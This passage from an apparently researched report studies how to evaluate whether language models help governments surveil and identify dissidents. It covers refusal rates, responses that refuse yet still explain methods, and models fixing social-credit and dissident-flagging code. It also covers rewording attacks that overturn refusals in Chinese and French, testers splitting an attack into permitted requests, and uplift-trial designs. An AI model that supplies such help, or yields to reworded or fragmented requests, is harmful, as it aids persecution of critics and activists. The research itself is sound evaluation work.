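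All five models complied with almost all of the coding tasks, even though Hall had made the purpose of the code obvious. GPT-5.4, which had resisted every open request, fixed a bug in a database of citizens' social credit scores without questioning its purpose, and improved a system for flagging posts that criticised officials. In a rare exception, Opus 4.6 declined to improve a program for identifying dissidents and disrupting their activities.

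Hall concludes that models can't yet evaluate the systems they help to build. That may only partly explain why they comply, because in another case Opus 4.6 raised a "significant concern" about the code and made the change anyway. Evaluators could test whether a model recognizes the code's purpose by showing it the same code in a separate session and asking what it is for. If the model answers correctly but still does the work, it understands the purpose and is willing to help.

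A single bug fix is of little use to an agency, but building a surveillance system takes thousands of such changes, and a contractor has to pay programmers to make them. Hall's coding results are therefore more relevant to the labour a model could save than to whether it would name anyone.

Many surveillance requests need no disguise because the same tasks have ordinary uses. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent wrote 55 plain requests based on reports of surveillance systems already in use. In spring 2026, they sent each request once to the free public version of ChatGPT without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 (60%).

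The model complied with all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance and with six of the seven about physical infrastructure such as camera networks. It complied less often with requests about automated monitoring of people (two of seven) and about disinformation and censorship (four of eleven). Excluding the disinformation and censorship requests raises the overall compliance rate to 66% (29 of 44).

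Hussain and Vincent caution that such rates describe only the requests in the set. They developed the requests by trial and error against ChatGPT and did not intend the set to represent what users ask. Many of the requests also have little to do with finding dissidents in bulk data.

OpenAI's models appear in all three studies, with very different results:

| Study | Model | Kind of request | Complied |
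|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | GPT-5.4 | Openly authoritarian | 0% |
| Pandey and colleagues | GPT-4o | Surveillance with no innocent reading | 16% |
| Hussain and Vincent | ChatGPT, version undisclosed | Plain, often with ordinary uses | 60% |
| Hall | GPT-5.4 | Routine coding for an authoritarian system | Almost all |

Some of the spread comes from differences between models and graders. The free website may have served a weaker model than GPT-5.4. But the graders can't explain the gap between 16% and 60%, because Hussain and Vincent also ran HarmBench on their responses and got 57%. The choice of requests probably matters most. Pandey and colleagues excluded requests with a possible innocent use, which made their responses easier to grade but also removed the kind of request that a sensible official would send.

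### Refusals that contain an answer

One plain request in Hussain and Vincent's set concerned suppressing protests. ChatGPT said it couldn't help identify or suppress dissidents, but then described how a government would combine camera footage, phone data and social media to identify organisers. To another request, about inferring the political views of many people, it responded by explaining the methods and declined only to supply a finished program. A grader who looked for a statement of refusal would have counted both responses as safe.

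Anthropic saw similar behaviour in Claude Mythos 5.1 on other subjects. The model sometimes refused an explicit request about illegal drugs but then gave related practical details. In an election test, it repeatedly declined to create a list of invented supporters but explained in its refusals how to make one.

These examples show that a model can refuse a request and also give a useful answer, but they don't show how useful the answer is. The quoted part of the protest response is no more specific than many newspaper reports on such systems, and an official who already runs one would learn nothing from it.

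Hussain and Vincent also examined how far automated graders can replace a person. One person labelled 110 responses, half to the plain requests and half to requests worded to overcome the model's safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 then graded the same responses under two sets of instructions, one of which warned that a response could contain a refusal and still provide help.

| Grader | Agreement with the human, without the warning | With the warning |
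|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 92.7% |

The human counted about two-thirds of the responses as compliant. Two graders who each marked two-thirds of the responses as compliant at random would agree 56% of the time, so these agreement rates are good but less impressive than they look. The warning reduced GPT-5's disagreements with the human from 17 to 8, which suggests that clear instructions can matter as much as the choice of grader. Most of Claude's disagreements were over responses that Claude counted as helpful but the human considered too slight.

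With only one human grader, the study can't show how often two people would disagree. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) used expert graders on 4,496 answers to questions about human rights. The experts' agreement was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated judge reproduced their labels with an F1 score of 89.8%. The models seldom rejected a right openly. They usually justified a violation in neutral terms, such as efficiency or managing risk, so a filter for refusals or abusive language would miss these answers. But the benchmark tests what models say about rights, and a model that answers well can still help build a system that violates them.

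Even a better grader couldn't use a yes-or-no label to record that a model refused the main task but supplied a usable part of it. Hussain and Vincent found four responses that combined a refusal with code, all to requests worded to overcome safeguards. HarmBench labelled all four harmless. The human grader also marked three of them as non-compliant, because the code did something narrower or safer than the user had asked for.

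Evaluators could instead record separately whether the model declined, what usable material the response contained, and how long a competent person would need to find the same material without the model. Estimating that time would bring a refusal test closer to measuring uplift. Hussain and Vincent leave the comparison with web search to future work. They expect that a skilled surveillance engineer could manage without ChatGPT, and that less skilled people and states with little technical capacity would gain more. They think ChatGPT helps mainly by gathering scattered information in one place and adapting it to the user's situation.

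### Surveillance in Anthropic's own tests

Developers publish documents called system cards that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's include a category of tests called "tracking and surveillance", in which another model plays a user who gradually steers a conversation towards harm. The score is the share of conversations in which Claude behaves appropriately throughout.

In June 2026 Anthropic substantially revised these conversations to keep up with changing threats, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 drew up categories for profiling people but declined to sort social media posts into them. Anthropic treats this as a sensible boundary. The refusal offers limited protection against an agency that wants the categories, because a cheaper model or a clerk could do the sorting.

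Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's system card. That result comes from the API, which lets customers connect their own software to the model, with no standing instructions from Anthropic. On Anthropic's chat website, such instructions improved the model's behaviour across subjects. The API result is more relevant to bulk data because people would process millions of posts with software, not through a chat window. Anthropic adds further safeguards to the API in normal use, and reports that these also reduced the problem.

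The same card introduces a test that includes profiling dissidents and activists. It runs ten conversations for each of sixteen scenarios, and some of the harmful work is presented as ordinary tasks, such as debugging code or classifying posts. Partial help counts as a failure. The test is closer to Hall's coding tasks than to a list of openly abusive requests, but it also covers fake personas and state propaganda, so its overall score doesn't isolate how the model responds to requests to profile dissidents and activists.

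Anthropic also gives Claude control of a computer and asks it to carry out 112 harmful tasks, which cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and abuse at scale. In an October update, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of them, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. But newer models don't always refuse more. Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75% in the September card, while its successor, Opus 5.5, refused 79.5%. Mythos 5.1 scored 85.7% in September and 87.5% in October, so small differences between models mean little. The published rates combine the three areas, so a model could do well overall and still be weak on surveillance.

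### The same request from different people

A request to match the names in two leaked files could come from a ministry looking for its critics, but also from police investigating a kidnapping, a journalist tracing the owners of a shell company, or a human-rights investigator looking for missing prisoners. Hussain and Vincent note that people have used facial recognition to identify dead soldiers and document war crimes.

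According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card, one of Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses is that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify. A security service might not need to lie about authorisation, since its officers may well have legal authority to search for dissidents.

Hall sets out the dispute over what models should do. One side fears that powerful models without firm values will become tools of repression, and wants developers to train them to resist. The other says elected governments and courts should decide which uses are legitimate, and private companies should not overrule them. On this view, a model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless for most public administration. Hall thinks both sides are partly right. The argument for deferring to governments is much weaker where the government is unelected and controls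 the courts, but a model often can't determine which country's officials are using it.

A test that contains only abusive requests rewards a model for refusing everything. Evaluators can avoid this by pairing each abusive request with a legitimate one that involves nearly the same work. For example, suppose two users each want to compare a leaked prison register with a list of names. In the legitimate version, the list comes from families searching for missing relatives. In the abusive version, it names people who signed a petition against the government, and the user wants to know which of them have a relative in prison who could be used as leverage.

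Evaluators would then report two error rates. Under-refusal is the share of abusive requests that the model fulfils, and over-refusal is the share of legitimate requests that it declines. Here are invented results for three models:

| Model | Under-refusal | Over-refusal | Abusive refused minus legitimate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Cautious | 10% | 40% | 50 points |
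| Selective | 20% | 5% | 75 points |

A conventional refusal test would rank these models in the order shown. The last column reverses that order because it measures how well a model distinguishes abusive requests from legitimate ones. Evaluations still need to report both error rates, since a model that complies with 20% of abusive requests may be unacceptable however helpful it is to everyone else.

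The pairs also need to vary in how they reveal the user's purpose. If the only difference is that one user claims to be a journalist, a model that believes every such claim will get a perfect score. Evaluators should therefore include abusive requests with respectable cover stories. They should also include pairs in which neither request gives any sign of purpose. Those two requests are identical, so any model will refuse both equally often on average, regardless of its training.

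When requests are identical, the right policy depends on who tends to send them. Suppose one in 10,000 people who want help comparing two lists works for a security service looking for critics. A model that refused them all would turn away 9,999 legitimate users to stop one official. That is worthwhile only if helping the official does about 10,000 times as much harm as helping an ordinary user does good. Refusing would prevent even less harm if the official could use another tool.

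Anthropic tests its models on both harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, though averaging over languages can hide poor results in one of them. On the API, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.3% of the harmful requests and declined none of the benign ones. With the chat website's standing instructions, the same underlying model gave a harmful response to 0.5% of the harmful requests and declined 0.3% of the benign ones. But these requests are all clearly harmful or clearly benign, and most of the difficult surveillance requests fall in between.

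Both error rates can also fall together. In a test of 61 harmful and 61 permitted security tasks, including creating software to monitor people without their consent, Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful tasks and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, compared with 66.6% and 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. But a blunt instruction can make a model much less useful for legitimate work, as Ko and colleagues' instruction to protect privacy did.

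### Whether providers could detect the work

Even a model that scored perfectly on matched pairs might never receive a request that is recognisably abusive. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting misuse because their system summarises profiles, computes embeddings and ranks candidates, and each of these steps looks like normal use. A recruitment agency does much the same with job applications. The prompt to rank candidates may not include the reason somebody wants the best match. If the ministry runs an open-weight model, no provider sees the requests.

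A provider could instead look for combinations of tasks across a customer's sessions. Summarising forum users and comparing lists of professional profiles are both common tasks. It is more suspicious when one account summarises thousands of pseudonymous users, compares them with named people and sorts the matches by confidence, particularly if the posts are about politics.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests offer some evidence for both positions. Anthropic reports that when the testing firm 10a Labs tried to get help with ransomware, it found that Anthropic's filters detected a developing attack once enough of its parts had appeared together. Testers from another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1 and in ten sessions divided an attack into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. According to the Anthropic system card, four of those sessions eventually led to a working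 attack, but only with help from a second, weaker model. The testers never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim.

Surveillance is probably harder to recognise than a cyberattack. A filter can learn the features of a finished attack program, but deanonymisation may produce a spreadsheet of names. The model's provider also faces the same base-rate problem as a ministry searching for dissidents. In an invented example, 100 of a provider's ten million accounts belong to agencies doing this work. A detector that flags 90% of them and 0.1% of all other accounts would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% would be correct.

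The detector could still be useful. At ten minutes per alert, staff could review the whole list in about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. Reaching a correct decision in those ten minutes would be harder. A reviewer may see that a customer is matching pseudonymous accounts to names and still not know whether the customer is a fraud investigator or a ministry's contractor. The customer's identity, its clients and the source of its data would be better evidence than the requests. Providers have caught some state-linked operations, but no one can tell from those cases what share they missed.

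Evaluators could measure that share by running a complete search on invented data through ordinary accounts, with the provider's agreement but without warning its reviewers. They could also measure the false-alarm rate by having other accounts do similar matching for recruitment or fraud prevention. The test should record how many names the system produced before anyone intervened, because closing an account after the search has finished does not protect the people it named.

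Looking across sessions also puts the people it is meant to protect at risk. The provider has to keep and examine records of its customers' activity, including that of journalists and exiles who use the same models to study leaked files. A government that can force the provider to hand over those records would gain a new source of bulk data.

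## Whether refusals hold across languages

A model that refuses a surveillance request in English may agree to the same request in another language. Refusal consistency is whether a model declines a request equally often when the request's language or wording changes. It matters here because many of the people states look for write in Uyghur, Tibetan, Persian or Arabic, while developers still concentrate safety training and testing on English, as Migone notes in *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026).

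The language of the request can differ from the language of the data. An officer who can't read Tibetan can ask in English or Chinese for a summary of Tibetan posts, so it would make little difference if the model refused less reliably in Tibetan. That weakness would matter more with a local contractor who works in the same language as the people being watched. Most multilingual refusal tests translate only the request, so they cover the contractor's case better than the officer's.

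### Harmful requests in general

Migone tested ten models in English and 78 languages with few digital resources, measuring how often a model gave an unsafe answer to a translated request after handling the English version safely. The average rate ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

Some of those failures would probably have happened without any translation. A model that refuses a request nine times out of ten will sometimes refuse the first time and comply the second, even when both requests are in English. The fairest comparison is therefore with a second attempt in English. Migone also found that garbled translations distorted the comparison between languages, and that nine of the ten models changed rank when the same responses were put through a different calculation.

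In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Koyejo (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Some of the largest gaps between languages on individual requests came from severe mistranslations, which native speakers confirmed.

A model can be competent in a less common language even if it seldom refuses harmful requests in that language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) presents evidence that these failures to refuse don't come from misunderstanding the request, which would probably make the answers useless too. Models refused fewer harmful requests in these languages but still answered harmless ones. Their internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, and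 strengthening the signal associated with refusal in well-resourced languages made one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, refuse again.

Safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, according to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). If that holds more widely, safety training in Turkish may carry over to Uyghur, but Tibetan has no close relative with a comparable amount of text. Common benchmarks are a poor guide to either language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that only one of the 14 languages in PolyRefuse, a widely cited set of test requests, is truly low-resourced.

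### Authoritarian requests in three languages

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models on requests closer to those a ministry would make. They adapted 96 requests from Hall's Dictatorship Eval, 12 in each of eight categories, and had professionals translate them into Chinese and French. Because 12 requests concern state surveillance, one request changes that category's refusal rate by about eight percentage points. The published results combine the categories.

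On 58 of these requests in English, DeepSeek refused 79% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 21%. Hall had found nearly the opposite for DeepSeek and a different Gemini model. The two studies used different versions and selections of requests, and Liu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. Differences this large between set-ups could easily hide a difference of a few percentage points between languages.

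Liu and colleagues also measured how well refusals survive rewording, using a larger set of 144 authoritarian requests. Software made up to 64 attempts to obtain an answer to each request that a model had refused. The table gives the share of refused requests for which it succeeded:

| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 32% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 38% | 35% |
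| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 60% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74% | 84% | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 88% | 58% | 27% |

The two most resistant models in English were much weaker in Chinese, while DeepSeek was weakest in English. Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary. Each column includes only requests the model had first refused in that language, so the columns don't cover the same requests. Even so, an evaluator who tested Claude only in English would have recorded a failure rate about a quarter of the rate in Chinese.

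### Helping citizens organise

A separate experiment in the same study tested whether models would help citizens with 216 political requests. The requests came from imaginary people who wanted to do something lawful and peaceful, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece. A model that refuses these requests fails the same people it would protect by refusing surveillance requests.

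The four main Chinese-developed models usually refused such requests openly in English when the activity was in China. In Chinese, they more often deflected, for example by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Liu and colleagues classed 23% of the political answers in Chinese as deflections, compared with 2% in English. Two AI reviewers coded the Chinese answers, and the researchers had not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements.

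The study's coding rules count an answer that only points to official channels as a refusal, so the 23% coded as "deflection" seems to consist mainly of answers that gave part of the help requested. A partial answer restricts a citizen organising a petition, but it still helps an official looking for the organisers. The result doesn't show that the models would deflect a surveillance request in Chinese, or that deflecting it would do any good.

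Differences in refusal rates can depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. When Liu and colleagues counted only open refusals, the refusal rate for Chinese-language requests about China was 18 percentage points higher than for those about other countries. When they also counted partial answers, the gap was 32 points.

Another part of the study resembles the sorting stage of a search for dissidents. Liu and colleagues gave the four models the same requests in Chinese and asked them to label the ones that involved organising other people. DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 never refused. They correctly labelled 99.8% of the requests that involved organising and 95.2% of those that only expressed a political view. The fourth model, Doubao, refused in 61 of the 72 cases that involved organising in China.

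The texts were formulaic, so real posts would be harder to label. The task also had no stated purpose, and models might refuse more often if the purpose were openly repressive. But three models that mostly declined, in English, to help citizens with political activity in China were willing to pick out the citizens' requests to organise.

### Tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes from several countries have run two joint exercises that include Persian and Mandarin. Neither has a category for state surveillance, but both cover private information.

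The first, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results.

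Privacy was an exception. One model's share of acceptable answers was about 8 points lower in English than in the best other language, and the other model's was 14 points lower. In English, the models often began with a warning and then supplied the information anyway.

In the exercise, automated grading was also less reliable in some languages than in others. The grader disagreed with human reviewers on 8.9% of answers in Persian, 10.6% in Mandarin and 18.9% in Japanese. Persian refusals often began with an explanation or offered a lawful alternative without saying "I can't help", possibly because a blunt refusal can seem rude. The grader missed refusals in Persian unless they came at the start of the answer.

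Grading errors can make refusal rates appear to differ between languages when they don't. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests in both English and Persian. If the grader recognises every English refusal but misses one in ten Persian ones, the measured refusal rate in Persian will be 72%.

In the second exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026) tested agents in nine languages on tasks such as retrieving someone else's chat history. They counted partial completion of a harmful task as a failure. Reviewers separately recorded whether the output was in the right language, made sense and matched what the agent had done. The last check matters because an agent can carry out a harmful task and then output a refusal.

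The institutes' network completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has members who speak several of the relevant languages, so it could add surveillance requests to a later exercise without building a new team.

### What models say about limiting rights

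A model's willingness to help may be related to how acceptable it judges the purpose to be. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge government actions that restricted people's rights. They combined 24 rights, two levels of severity, three situations (normal times, civil unrest or a natural disaster) and eight languages to make 1,152 scenarios. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement).

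Models endorsed restrictions least in English and Spanish, slightly more in Romanian, Zulu, Arabic and Russian, and most in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 was the most extreme case, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In a second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights, 11 models averaged 2.85 in English, 3.00 in Romanian, 3.07 in Russian and 3.39 in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest scores, but it too endorsed restrictions more in Chinese (2.55) than in English (2.07).

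Standing instructions, which a ministry can write for its own tools, had a larger effect than language. Telling a model to defend government authority rather than individual rights raised its average score in English by 3.1 points on the five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted such instructions the most overall, but less well in Romanian and Chinese than in English.

The grades may contain errors. Two human reviewers gave the same score to only 56% of a sample of 100 answers, though their scores were within one point of each other on 95%. The researchers machine-translated the scenarios and translated the answers back into English for grading. In a check on one model, the Zulu answers looked more favourable to restrictions when graded in English translation than when graded in Zulu.

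The link to surveillance is also indirect. Privacy is one of the 24 rights, but no scenario contains a request for the model to carry out, so these scores can't replace a refusal test.

### The country named in the request

Changing the country in a request can change a model's answer even when the language stays the same. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in English to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that enforce laws against political criticism and 14% of those about five places that do not.

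Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names and places to each culture when translating requests, because literal translations can sound unnatural. But if the English request mentions London and the Persian one mentions Tehran, any difference in refusals could come from the country or from the language.

Evaluators could separate the effects of country and language by testing each country in each language. A test with two countries and two languages would have four versions of every request. Evaluators should report the effect of language separately for each country, because it may differ. In the experiment on political activity by citizens, naming China increased refusals by 62 points in English but by 18 in Chinese.

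### Designing a multilingual test

A sound test starts with parallel requests, which ask for the same thing in every language. Evaluators should write some of them in Persian or Uyghur first and translate them into English, so that English isn't always the more natural version. Two native speakers should check each request for meaning, tone and register. Vij and colleagues used formal Persian, but people may write to a chatbot in informal Persian, which differs substantially. Translating a request back into English and comparing it with the original can catch major errors, but it won't show whether the wording sounds strange.

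The set should include matched legitimate requests in each language, as any refusal test should. The language of the invented data attached to each request should vary independently of the request's own language, because an officer may ask in one language about posts written in another.

Each model should then answer every request several times in each language, in a fresh session each time. Repetition shows how much answers vary within one language, the baseline for judging differences between languages. The Oversight Board used five repetitions, while Vij and colleagues based most of their results on a single run.

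Evaluators also need to check the grader separately in every language. Native speakers could label about 200 answers in each, without seeing the grader's labels. If the grader's labels differed from theirs on 9% of the answers, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 13%. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, used a native speaker in this way to check an automated grader.

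The labels should separate refusals from deflections, partial help, full help and unusable answers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for treating safety as a choice between refusing and complying, and notes that poor grammar can be mistaken for a safety failure. Replies in the wrong language need a label too, since one model that Vij and colleagues tested answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

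Usefulness needs its own score, as these invented results for 100 abusive requests show:

| Response | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80 | 50 |
| Deflection without help | 5 | 10 |
| Unusable answer | 0 | 30 |
| Useful help, partial or full | 15 | 10 |

The refusal rate is 30 points lower in the second language, but an official would get more useful answers in English. Most of the additional answers in the second language are nonsense. A later model that writes the language fluently could give useful answers to the same prompts with the same refusal rate, so evaluators should repeat the test whenever a model's language skills improve.

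### Testing whether a gap is real

Suppose a model answers 200 abusive requests once in English and once in a second language, with these invented results:

| | Refused in second language | Not refused in second language |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in English | 150 | 16 |
| Not refused in English | 4 | 30 |

The model refuses 166 requests in English and 154 in the second language, or 83% and 77%. The gap is 6 points.

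McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 20 requests with different outcomes in the two languages. If language made no difference, those 20 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(16 − 4)² / (16 + 4) = 144 / 20 = 7.2

By an approximate calculation, the probability of a split at least this uneven occurring by chance is about 0.007. With only 20 differing requests, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 2 to 10 points.

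Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some requests are much easier to refuse than others. If an evaluator treated the results as two unrelated sets of 200, p would be about 0.13, and the gap could be mistaken for chance.

Vij and colleagues found 21 cases out of 496 in which the English answer was acceptable and the Persian one was not, but we can't infer a weakness in Persian without comparing that number with the number of reverse cases. In their Cantonese comparison, failures in only one language were about equally likely to be in Cantonese or in English.

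An evaluator who compares English with ten other languages is also likely to find some gaps by chance. A simple correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by ten, and the result above would miss the new threshold of 0.005. If each request has several answers per language, the evaluator should compare refusal rates request by request, because ten answers to one request are less informative than one answer to each of ten requests.

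The average gap also understates what a persistent official could obtain. The model would refuse someone who tried both languages on only 150 of the 200 requests, or 75%. Some of that drop from 83% comes from trying twice, so the evaluator should measure how many requests the model refuses twice in English. If that figure were 80%, switching languages would account for five points of the drop and trying again for the other three.

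## Designing a controlled trial of uplift for human analysts

Most of the experiments described so far involved no analysts, so they don't measure uplift. Measuring it requires a randomised controlled trial, which assigns analysts at random to work with or without a model. The two groups should then be about equal in skill and motivation.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of whether language models help people identify dissidents or anyone else. Trials in other fields suggest how to design one and what can go wrong.

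### Two biology trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

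Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This surprised many experts, according to a trial co-author's post for METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems. A model had already outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models were useless. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. People with models also got further on average, and their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A trial on identification should likewise record partial progress, such as whether an analyst had the right person on a shortlist.

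*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Identifying someone from text is also done at a computer, so this is probably a better guide than the laboratory trial. But only ten people did the written tasks, each alternating between working with models and without them.

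### Trials with analysts

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published trial to the one needed here. Thirty German soldiers had half an hour to answer questions about a poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. Half had a keyword search, and the other half had software, based partly on a language model, that answered questions and summarised articles. The software group averaged 18.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the keyword group.

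The software helped with short factual questions but made no significant difference on those that needed a longer argument. Identification could resemble either kind, since the answer is a single name but the evidence for it is often ambiguous. The time limit probably matters too. Seven experienced analysts, who had only the keyword search and no deadline, took almost four hours on average. A half-hour test may therefore mostly measure how quickly people get through the articles.

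Evaluators can recruit working analysts for such studies. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 American intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements about whether images were real. A study advertised by the UK's College of Policing compares how police and intelligence staff make decisions with and without a simulated AI risk score. Participants do not have to identify anyone in either study.

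Officers who hunt for dissidents are unlikely to volunteer, so a trial would probably need stand-ins. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies, describes reliance on stand-ins for real adversaries as a recurring problem. Fraud investigators, former police officers and journalists who work with public records have similar skills but different incentives. They may hesitate to name someone on weak evidence where a security officer would not. Evaluators could partly correct for this by paying a bonus for each correct name and adjusting the size of the deduction for each wrong one.

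### A trial with three conditions

The evaluators first invent a population of, say, 100,000 people, with registers, leaked customer files, web pages and pseudonymous accounts. They therefore know every correct answer, as in the test with an invented organisation, and put no real person at risk. They divide the accounts into 80 batches of 200. In each batch, 20 accounts belong to somebody in the files and 180 do not, though some of the 180 closely resemble people in the files.

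Next they recruit 160 novices and 160 trained analysts. They randomly assign half of each group to use conventional tools, including a search engine, a database, and software for record linkage and network analysis. The other half get the same tools plus a model. Each batch goes to one person in each of the four resulting groups, so no group gets easier accounts. The model also works through all 80 batches alone after a technician sets it up.

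Each participant has eight hours. Every hour, they submit a list of the names they have found so far, with a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. Zhang and colleagues collected interim answers in a similar way. The hourly lists show whether the model helps participants find more correct names by the end or only helps them find the same names sooner.

The evaluators analyse novices and trained analysts separately because an average across both groups could hide a large gain among novices. Suppose the share who succeed rises from 5% to 35% among novices and stays at 60% among trained analysts. The average gain is 15 points, which describes neither group and would obscure the finding that an agency could now replace some of its specialists with clerks.

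Before the trial starts, the evaluators publish a plan that specifies the outcomes, the analysis and the rules for excluding participants. Participants will know whether they have a model, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. However, software can score the answers, so nobody who knows a participant's group has to do it.

A model can't recognise invented people from its training, the way it might recognise a journalist with years of signed articles. A trial that uses them would therefore understate the model's usefulness against well-known critics.

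### Three outcomes

The main outcome is the number of correct identifications per hour at a fixed precision, such as 90%. Without a fixed precision, a group could raise its score by guessing more often. The evaluators use a pilot to find the confidence level above which 90% of each group's names are correct, then count only the names above that level in the main trial.

Evaluators can't just count the names that participants call 90% certain. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers that participants were completely sure of were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. A group might not reach 90% precision at any confidence level, in which case the evaluators should report that as a result.

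The other two outcomes are the number of innocent people wrongly named and the cost per correct identification. Here are invented results for the trained analysts, assuming that staff cost $40 an hour:

| | Conventional tools | Same tools plus model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 640 | 640 | 20 |
| Correct names at 90% precision | 320 | 640 | 480 |
| Innocent people wrongly named | 36 | 71 | 53 |
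| Correct names per staff hour | 0.5 | 1 | 24 |
| Cost of staff and model | $25,600 | $28,800 | $3,600 |
| Cost per correct name | $80 | $45 | $7.50 |

The model doubles the analysts' output at the same precision, so it also doubles the number of innocent people they accuse. Precision would be lower in real use, where far fewer than 10% of accounts would have a match, so evaluators should also publish the separate error rates.

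The figures in the last column would change the agency's decision. Analysts with the model find 160 more people than the model alone, for an extra $25,200, or about $158 each. That is almost twice what the agency paid per name before it had a model. An agency short of money would probably use the model alone, while one determined to find everybody would keep its analysts.

### Setting the threshold for "meaningful"

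A statistically significant result can be too small to matter, so the published plan should also state how large an uplift would count as meaningful. If the threshold is a doubling of correct names per hour, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.2 to 3.1 would show meaningful uplift, 0.9 to 1.6 would rule it out, and 1.3 to 2.7 would be inconclusive. Hong and colleagues' main result would also be inconclusive by this rule, since their interval includes both a doubling and no effect.

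A threshold of doubling is arbitrary unless somebody connects it to harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the biology trial found a fivefold uplift, human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely. Evaluators could similarly ask human rights lawyers and former intelligence officers how much uplift would make them expect twice as many arrests. The answers would be opinions, but the experts would give them before seeing which threshold the model passed.

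After a pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. It prefers to describe how AI changes people's behaviour. Such descriptions are useful, and the trial should log searches and questions to the model so that evaluators can explain its results. But a developer deciding whether to release a model or tighten its refusals faces a yes-or-no choice, and can't determine from a description alone how much uplift is too much.

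### How many people the trial needs

The calculation is simplest if each participant either succeeds or fails. Suppose success means naming at least eight people correctly and no more than one wrongly, and that 20% of participants would succeed without a model and 40% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.4

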